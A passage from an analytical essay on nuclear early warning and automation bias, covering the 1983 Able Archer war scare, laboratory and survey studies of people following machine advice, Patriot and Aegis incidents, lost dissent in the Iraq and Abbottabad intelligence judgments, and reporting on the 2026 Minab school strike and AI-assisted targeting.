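- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions.

According to Gordievsky, Moscow also sent its stations in Western Europe a telegram on 8 or 9 November about a raised alert at American bases. Miles reports that no copy has turned up in the archives and that KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not remember one.

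Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that some Soviet air units had raised their readiness. He recommended that American forces not raise theirs in response, and they did not. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, this decision may have prevented an accidental nuclear war.

The Advisory Board was less generous, calling the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" because nobody had told Perroots that the Soviets might fear an attack. American intelligence did not learn the full extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise. Perroots made a good decision, but he did not know about the danger he is now credited with averting. He grew more worried as he learned more, and the letter of complaint he wrote when he retired in 1989 led to the board's inquiry.

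### How two warning systems can alarm each other

A country that fears attack may disperse its aircraft and bring warheads out of storage. It would take the same steps before launching an attack, so the other side counts them as indicators of an attack and takes precautions of its own. Both sides can then become more alarmed even though neither intends to attack.

Suppose each alliance answers any rise in the other's readiness with a rise half as large, and NATO starts by going up 10 points for an exercise. The Warsaw Pact responds with 5, NATO adds 2.5, and the steps keep shrinking until NATO is up by about 13 points and the Pact by about 7. If r is the fraction that each side matches, NATO's total rise is:

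10 ÷ (1 − r²)

If each side matches 90% of the other's rise, NATO ends up about 53 points higher. If each matches all of it, the formula gives no limit, and readiness climbs until something else stops it. But if NATO does not respond to the Pact's first step, the exchange ends with NATO up 10 and the Pact up 5. Whatever his reasons, Perroots's recommendation had this effect.

Not responding is dangerous if the other side is about to attack, so a commander needs to know whether it is. The answer depends partly on what his own side has been doing. Suppose a Soviet air alert has a 90% chance of occurring before an attack and a 1% chance in an ordinary week. The likelihood ratio is 90, so an alert would raise a 0.1% chance of attack to about 8%. Now suppose NATO is practising nuclear war that week, and the Soviets respond to such exercises with an alert half the time. The ratio falls to 1.8,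 and an alert would raise the chance of attack only to about 0.2%.

American analysts often lacked the information for this comparison. Officials told the Advisory Board that they could not match secret American activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it, because commanders had wide freedom in exercising their forces. The board did not try to do so either. A modern fusion system that receives reports only on the adversary would have the same weakness.

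The United States may itself have supplied some of the alarming evidence. The FBI noted that American agencies had sometimes given their double agents material on military plans to pass to the other side. Some of that material could have suggested that the United States was preparing to strike first.

American analysts also misinterpreted missing evidence. They had signs of raised readiness in some Soviet units and no information about others, and apparently assumed that the others had not raised theirs. They then reasoned that the Soviet Union would have alerted more of its forces if it had feared an attack. That argument is sound only for units the Americans could observe.

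### How dangerous was it?

In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. American intelligence agencies repeated this view in two formal estimates in 1984. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected it in 1990. When the board's report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) announced that the war scare had been real.

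Part of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The broader claim is that in the early 1980s some Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war and might use it. The narrower claim is that during Able Archer they thought an attack was about to begin and considered striking first.

The Advisory Board has good evidence for the broader claim. Kryuchkov and others warned of an American attack in secret speeches and orders as well as in public. These warnings could have been only propaganda if the Soviets meant the secret ones to leak, which American analysts concluded in 1985 was very unlikely. Miles accepts that Soviet leaders were worried about American superiority, but in his sources they feared being dominated or stumbling into war more than a surprise attack. In July 1981, some weeks after his speech to the KGB, Andropov told the East German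 security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

The board was more cautious about Able Archer itself than many later writers. It had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets but said the depth of that concern was "difficult to gauge". Its evidence of a Soviet alert did not depend on Gordievsky, since much of it apparently came from technical collection. But an alert at air bases does not establish motive, since the units' commanders may have wanted only to be ready, or to be seen to be ready.

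Miles has strong evidence against the narrower claim. East German military intelligence knew the script of the exercise beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored the alliance's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order. Several senior officers and officials later said nobody had expected an attack, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, said the exercise had never come up in that body. Miles adds that only six weeks earlier, the General Staff had readily accepted a duty officer's judgement that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

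He also shows that the popular story involves circular reporting. Four published accounts of panic in Moscow all rest on Gordievsky's memory, and later books cite those accounts or each other.

Some of Miles's other arguments are weaker. He notes that the Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. But the board had information that only a few members took part in security deliberations, and Andropov, by now the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to his sickbed. He also argues that the Soviets ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, which they would have been very unlikely to do if they were frightened. The board, however, reported that the flights were suspended until 10 November, and Miles elsewhere dates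 the nuclear part of the exercise from the 7th.

The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that some Soviet leaders had a lasting fear and that some air units really went on alert, but it does not show that anyone in charge was preparing to start a war that week. Some doubt will remain while the KGB's archives stay closed and American censors withhold much of what the board wrote about the alert.

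## Why people accept a machine's assessment

People with automation bias usually believe the machine, or never look at the instrument that would show it to be wrong. This differs from the case of the KGB officers in London, who passed on alarming reports that they did not believe. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and later with aircraft identification tasks and fictional nuclear crises.

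### Four proposed causes

Checking a machine's assessments takes work, and if the system is right 94 times in 100, about 94 of every 100 checks will find no error. An officer who receives 50 assessments in a shift and needs ten minutes to verify each would spend more than eight hours on checking. She has to take most of them on trust, and will probably check the ones that look odd.

People may also trust a computer's judgment over their own. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who ran many of the early experiments, suggested that users treat a computer as an authority and obey it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The article adds that a pilot who has not followed events closely may assume he has missed something, rather than that the machine is wrong.

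A third possible explanation is divided attention, since someone with several displays to watch may neglect whatever the machine is already monitoring. A fourth is diffused responsibility. People clap less loudly in a group than alone, and Skitka thinks they similarly make less effort when a computer is part of the team.

These causes can lead to the same mistake. An officer who acts on a false alarm may have failed to look at the contrary evidence, may have read it and discounted it, or may have looked at it without taking it in.

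### The first laboratory result

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. Skitka gave the fullest account of the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students spent just over an hour at a screen, using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions.

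| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six false instructions | 65% | – |
| Correct on the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Correct on all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six false instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points where it worked and lowered it by about 52 where it failed. At those rates, if all errors were equally harmful, the aid would be worth having as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. In the experiment it failed on 12%. In warning, however, errors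 are plainly not equally harmful. Sending one fleet to sea by mistake could outweigh the benefit of a year of well-sorted routine reports.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its false instructions, so blind faith in the computer cannot be the whole explanation. The results also give little support to the idea that divided attention was a cause. Students with the aid did no better at the joystick task, so they apparently did not give that task the attention the aid saved them. They also reported working just as hard as the students without it.

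Diffused responsibility is a better explanation. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more false instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. But they answered that question after the trials, so some may have agreed as a way to explain to themselves what they had just done.

In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together, all with the aid. Across both groups, they followed an average of 3.25 of the six false instructions, and the pairs did no better than the students working alone. If the second person had caught errors independently and at the same rate as the first, the pairs would have followed about 1.8. The second person also had multiplication problems to do, which may resemble the competing tasks in an office.

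Neither experiment included a human adviser who gave false instructions, so the 65% could reflect either a special trust in machines or a general habit of following instructions.

### Professional pilots

Professional pilots, who have more to lose than psychology students, did no better in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that Aviation Today describes. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other signs of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. When the experimenters then triggered a false message, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

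Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested airline pilots in highly computerized cockpits, and found that some of them "remembered" signs that had not been there. An officer who acted on a false warning could therefore sincerely tell an inquiry that other evidence had confirmed it. In the same study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but that might well be because conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

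### Nine thousand people and an unknown aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, added the missing comparison with a human adviser. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then saw ten more aircraft, partly hidden, for 7 or 10 seconds each. After each answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could then change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

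Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. They switched more often for the human adviser than for the AI when both were fully trained, but more often for the AI when both were still in training. So people did not always prefer machines, though they seem to have given an unfinished algorithm more benefit of the doubt than a human trainee.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience of it switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate amount, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, the rapid spread of GenAI.mil could at first make the problem worse by moving many users from no experience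 to a little.

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching to the AI's answer is also not necessarily an error. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from almost anyone who claims to be trained. Consistent with this, participants who got every practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

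### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They recruited from a compulsory course in international relations, so the cadets came from all fields of study, and offered them a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

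This time the researchers counted errors, and only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where a participant could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
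| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Its figures are about twice those in the row above because the AI was wrong in about half the rounds. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The sample is small, with only 20 such errors by cadets, but the estimated ranges for the two groups do not overlap (at most 12.1% for cadets and at least 15.0% for the public).

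The true gap may be larger, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's. If participants were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it about 11% of the time, and members of the public about 35%.

It is much less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and West Point's teaching about AI helped, but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas among the public agreement led by 27 percentage points. The cadets also rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested, switching 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in training. Whether the adviser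 was an AI or a human made almost no difference.

But in the study's statistical model, a person's background in AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They had passed a selective admissions process, they all attended one American academy while the public came from nine countries, and they were far better at recognizing the aircraft. The study used only five practice rounds to adjust for skill. Cadets also changed their answers less often whoever was advising them, which could reflect sound judgement or stubbornness.

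The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on knowing about technology. Their argument holds for identifying the aircraft but not for judging the AI adviser, because by 2025 a student who read the words "AI algorithm" had probably noticed made-up information in a chatbot's answers.

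The last row of the table shows the study's measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were equally averse, and that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. They acknowledge that some people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it rather than because they distrusted the AI.

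The AI was right in about half the rounds, so 45% of all rounds means that about nine in ten people did not switch after correct advice. Many of them must have already had the right answer and had nothing to change, yet the figures apparently include them as averse. The study is decent evidence that cadets are harder to mislead, but it provides very little evidence on whether they would accept a correction.

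### A false nuclear warning

The experiment closest to real warning work is a small one from an undergraduate thesis, in which 113 people judged five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw an AI system's assessment of the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, the participants learned what North Korea had done.

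In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31% launched, compared with 9% of those without an AI. The percentages imply 11 of 35 people and 3 of 34, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. In a third group, whose AI had made one obvious mistake earlier, 9% launched.

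Two features of the study make it hard to call this pure bias. The participants had no human adviser for comparison, so an equally confident general might have persuaded them too. They had also just watched the AI judge four crises well. Most of them had no relevant expertise, and it is not obviously foolish for a non-expert to think that a system with a good record has spotted a pattern in 25 indicators. It is alarming that they launched nuclear weapons based on the AI's assessment, but the launches were hypothetical.

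### From a survey to a command post

Real stakes could weaken or strengthen the effect. An officer who might start a war has a strong reason to check carefully, but fear and fatigue make checking harder. The pilots who shut down an engine were also in a simulator, so the strongest evidence that the problem persists in real danger comes from accidents, such as those with the Patriot missile described below.

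A 22-year-old cadet also differs from a 50-year-old commander, who knows far more about war and has probably seen equipment fail, but may have less experience of AI and less time. Seniority does not necessarily protect against automation bias. False computer suggestions have made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. Commanders also rarely see the machine's output directly, because their staff select and rewrite it first.

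The AI in the aircraft surveys was also less reliable than a working fusion system would be. It was wrong half the time, although participants were not told so, and a fusion system with that error rate would soon be withdrawn. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who resists an unfamiliar AI's advice in a ten-round survey might therefore accept the advice of a system that has been right every day for a year.

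The advice was also a single word, "friendly" or "enemy", which a participant could check against a picture. A fused assessment may contain a dozen claims in smooth prose, most of them true, and recognizing several of the facts may make a reader more likely to believe the one false connection between them. The reader also has no picture of an adversary's intentions to check the assessment against. Kahn and colleagues had to leave out the rounds in which part of the aircraft was completely hidden, because nobody could have verified the advice, but warning officers mostly work in such conditions.

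Whether people know that advice comes from an AI also matters. Every participant knew whether the adviser was an AI. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that AI was involved, so any doubts they had about AI could not have helped them. Only the analyst was in a position like that of the participants.

Extra time helps less than one might expect. The aircraft surveys allowed seconds for one picture, while a commander may have ten minutes for an assessment. But if the assessment merges 30 reports, he has only 20 seconds for each, assuming he can get them at all.

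Finally, the surveys could detect only one of the two kinds of error. Participants always got advice before they could change an answer, so nobody could miss something because the AI had failed to mention it. The main evidence for such errors of omission still comes from Skitka's students, who missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce.

### Patriot, Aegis and the effect of training

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. With either system, a crew can identify targets by hand, let the system pick out threats and then decide whether to fire, or let it fire unless somebody stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army and Navy used the two systems.

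During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for enemy targets, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to the CSET report, the board found a series of failures by people and machines, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission.

The Army preferred to operate the Patriot missile system automatically because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and, in one description the report quotes, to trust the system "without question".

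In some of the 2003 incidents, the system misidentified a track while it was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement, so a human formally made the decision. One researcher quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system."

The Army's default was a response to ballistic missiles, which arrive so fast that a crew has almost no time to deliberate, and an operator who tries to may be dead before he finishes. The same habit was disastrous with friendly aircraft. Still, people should sometimes leave a machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer handles it more safely. Trust in a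 machine becomes a bias only when it exceeds the machine's reliability at that particular task.

The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several of them took part in identifying each track, even when Aegis could do so automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. Yet the Aegis crew of the Vincennes had shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. The CSET report presents this as the reverse of the Patriot error, because the system worked and the crew misread it. That is largely fair, although the crew also received a misleading transponder reply.

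The comparison between Patriot and Aegis crews shows that similar machines can produce quite different habits, and that a service teaches those habits through its default settings and drills, perhaps without meaning to. A few accidents are not enough to judge which service had the better policy, because the crews faced different threats and nobody knows how many mistakes each approach prevented.

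### Distrust and selective trust

Some people are too reluctant to rely on machines, so making users more sceptical will not always help. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research on this algorithm aversion, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was normally very reliable. In their own survey, people with little trust in AI hardly cared whether the algorithm had undergone extensive testing, so better testing would do little to persuade them.

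Caution about an AI can be hard to tell apart from aversion to it. In the nuclear survey, people who had seen the AI fail once did not follow its false alarm, which was the right decision. They might also have ignored a true alarm, but the experiment did not include one. If a warning officer dismisses a correct alert because the system was wrong last month, a city could be destroyed.

The same person can show both tendencies, depending on the machine's answer. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank. The participants came from its network of younger professionals and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information and input from an AI system.

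Participants' trust in the AI was "highly selective". They embraced its output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. The AI sometimes made them overconfident, but at other times it exposed hidden assumptions or led them to consider more alternatives. The organizers wanted to provoke discussion, not to measure anything, so the finding is an observation about one group and not an estimate of how common the behaviour is. It is still plausible, because people treat newspapers and colleagues the same way.

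Selective trust could also explain why research finds both bias and aversion. Studies will tend to find bias when the advice is what people want to hear, and aversion when it contradicts them. The aircraft surveys mostly avoided this problem because few people have strong feelings about wing shape.

### When the assessment confirms a fear

A commander who already suspects an attack is a much harder case, and the experiments provide little evidence about it. The aircraft surveys counted how often advice changed an answer, and when the AI agreed with a participant, there was no change to count. The data therefore cannot distinguish participants who stopped thinking once the AI agreed from those who went back and checked the aircraft's tail.

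Selective trust can turn balanced evidence into alarm. Suppose a commander puts the chance of an attack at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then receives four independent assessments from a machine. Two are five times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not, and the other two are five times as likely to appear if it is not. Together they cancel out, so his estimate should stay at 20%. If he accepts both alarming assessments but dismisses one of the reassuring ones as a software error, his odds become 5 to 4, and he now thinks an attack is more likely than not (56%). Because he overruled the machine once, he may still believe he is exercising independent judgment.

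The system may add to the imbalance if the commander's staff ask it only for signs of an attack, as in Moore's example of the suspected house. The commander then hears his own suspicion repeated by what seems to be a separate source. It can also become unclear who is responsible for the assessment, because the commander relies on the system's analysis while the analyst who ran it relies on him to judge what it means.

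The commander may still be right to fear an attack, and if he distrusted every assessment that agreed with him, he would miss real attacks. A system's agreement should make him more confident if the system used new and independent reports, but it adds little if the system used the reports that had already alarmed him. To tell which it used, he needs the question his staff typed and a list of the reports behind the assessment.

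## What happens to dissent and alternative readings

A commander who asks for the reports behind an assessment may still not learn that anyone disagreed with it. Agencies can record a disagreement as a dissent, a formal statement that an analyst or agency does not accept the main judgment. But many doubts never become formal dissents, because the analyst keeps quiet or writes the doubt down somewhere the people drafting the assessment never look. Even a recorded dissent can disappear when someone shortens the text. Fusion makes such losses more likely, since its purpose is to turn many views into one.

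### Judgments built on judgments

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq's weapons, which they had written in under three weeks. They stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

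In July 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its published inquiry that most of the main judgments overstated the evidence or were unsupported by it. In a few important places it blamed "layering", meaning that analysts had based a new judgment on an earlier one without carrying forward its uncertainty.

The judgment on chemical weapons rested on a chain of inferences. Satellites had photographed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots. Analysts took the trucks for decontamination vehicles, inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and then inferred that it had resumed production and enlarged its stock within the previous year. In 2005 a presidential commission found that much of this depended on the trucks, which could have had ordinary uses. It also found that American satellites had begun photographing such sites far more often, which could explain why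 activity seemed to have increased.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the trucks are decontamination vehicles. If they are, there is an 80% chance that the depot is handling chemical weapons, and if it is, a 70% chance that Iraq made some of them recently. Together, these steps support only about a 50% probability of recent production (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). An author who treats the first two steps as certain will write 70%. The overall probability could be higher than 50%, because Iraq might also have produced weapons that left no trace at this depot, but any further confidence would need other evidence.

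Fusion software can add layers of inference much faster than a committee can. If one program stores the label "decontamination vehicle" in a database without its 90% probability, the next program to use that record will treat the label as an observation.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on what he said, but did not let American officers interview him. Other sources seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, yet American intelligence agencies still used that source's report in October. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

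The agencies did record their disagreement about the aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and the CIA and most other agencies thought they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that and probably meant for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy about the tubes, and also saw no compelling case that Iraq had an integrated nuclear weapons programme.

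A clear majority of agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, but counting agencies gives one with no centrifuge engineers the same weight as one with many. The count can also overstate the dissent. The State Department wrote that it accepted the judgment of the Energy Department's experts, so the two dissents on the tubes were largely one technical opinion. Energy agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, although the tubes were the main physical evidence for that. Neither department was right about everything, and neither dissented from the main judgments on chemical and biological weapons.

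The dissent was hard to find in the full estimate and less explicit in the public version. The State Department's remark that reports of Iraqi uranium purchases in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex, about sixty pages after the passage it disputed. In the public version, the CIA wrote only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and did not name the two departments. It also removed many phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read as statements of fact. People made these changes without a language model, but an officer who asks one to summarise a 90-page estimate in half a page is requesting similar cuts.

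### A range becomes one number

In the spring of 2011 the CIA thought that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Its analysts had traced one of his couriers there but had no photograph of Bin Laden at the house. According to Mark Bowden's book *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA team told President Barack Obama that he was 95% sure. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and others went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama said the odds were really fifty-fifty, and later complained that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". He ordered the raid, which found Bin Laden in the compound.

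One view is that Obama should have averaged the figures. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The table shows this score for four figures from the range.

| Estimate | Squared error if Bin Laden is there | Squared error if he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
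| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the four errors | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Error of the average estimate (69%) | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The average does better than the typical adviser whether or not Bin Laden is in the house. This holds for any set of estimates, because:

error of the average = mean error of the advisers − variance of their estimates

The more the advisers' probability estimates differ, the more a president gains by averaging them instead of choosing one at random. The best adviser's estimate is still more accurate than the average, but nobody knew in advance who the best adviser was. The raid did not show this either, because a careful adviser could have estimated a 60% chance that Bin Laden was there, even though he was.

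The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued in a 2015 article on these meetings that one can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single figure. They would also state how far new information might move that figure. On this view, Obama had no reason to be confused by the spread.

The opposing view is that a single number leaves out why the advisers differ, which determines how their estimates should be combined. Suppose two advisers start from even odds and each reach 80%. Averaging gives 80% regardless of what evidence they used. That is a sensible joint answer if they read the same file, but if each has independent evidence, their 4-to-1 odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the joint answer is 94%.

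By Bowden's account, Morell told Obama that the advisers all had the same information and disagreed because of their past experience. Those with recent successes against al-Qaeda were confident, while those who remembered the Iraq estimate were cautious. Morell thought the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. If Morell was right about his colleagues, averaging their figures was reasonable, because their disagreement came from temperament and experience rather than separate evidence.

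But suppose the gap had come from a single question. The CIA had watched a man who walked in the compound's garden, and could not identify him. An adviser at 95% might have believed he was Bin Laden, and an adviser at 40% might have believed he was a relative. A clear photograph would then have changed both estimates substantially. A president who heard only "69%" would not have known that such a photograph was worth waiting for, or that he could ask how long it would take to get one. The average is therefore most useful when a leader has to act at once, and the reasons matter more when there is still time to collect evidence. Waiting was risky in this case, because a leak could have sent Bin Laden into hiding.

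A user who sees only a single confidence score from a fusion program is in a worse position than Obama, who could ask each adviser to explain. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a fictional naval crisis in which leaders unite behind a machine's 92% confidence score. Years later, investigators trace the score to a data mismatch that had paired unrelated information. The mistake is an ordinary association error, which a user can't detect from a percentage alone.

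### The analyst's note about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts are higher. The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the compound appears between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

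According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst had noticed the change and entered remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. Nobody had linked that tool to the official database the military draws its targets from, and the remarks never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without updating the database.

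It is not certain how clear the note was. The newspaper's summary calls it a warning that the site had become a school, but in the article itself the reporters write only that the analyst remarked on changes. They add that The New York Times had earlier described an analyst who thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The wording matters because a note saying "this is now a school" ought to stop a strike, while one saying "new wall on the north side" might not.

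Unlike the note, other warnings were inside the targeting system. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts about records that needed fresh checks. Three people told CNN that commanders set these alerts aside. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike.

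Linking the databases would have fixed the missing note but not the ignored alerts. According to CNN, much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Many records may therefore have carried the same alert, in which case it could not have singled out the school, and someone would have had to check the old records one by one. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and spending an hour on each would have occupied 25 people for a 40-hour week. That is a modest effort for a planned war if 25 qualified people are available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

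American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review disputes about what a site is, along with any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but whether it used this process remains unclear, according to The Decoder.

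All of this comes from unnamed people, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intend to withhold it until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. Much of the coverage comes from Bloomberg's reporters, so similar articles in several newspapers do not confirm each other. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* summarizes separate findings by United Nations experts, who concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected the experts' report. The finding about the point of impact fits the account of an outdated record, since it means the missiles went where planners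 had sent them.

AI's role is much less clear than that of the old record. In March, before investigators had submitted their findings, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts compiling target lists (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

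The officials who described the inquiry in September attributed a limited role to AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Planners had entered the site into Maven under its old label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

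If the officials are right, this was an error of omission like those in the flight simulator, because staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Their account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which warnings appeared and commanders overrode them. Both could be true if different people saw different screens. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports shows that Claude handled the Minab record or that a language model mistook a school for a naval base. There is fairly good evidence that people left a false label in a database for years, and moderate evidence that some of them trusted software to catch such labels.

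### Agreement between users of the same model

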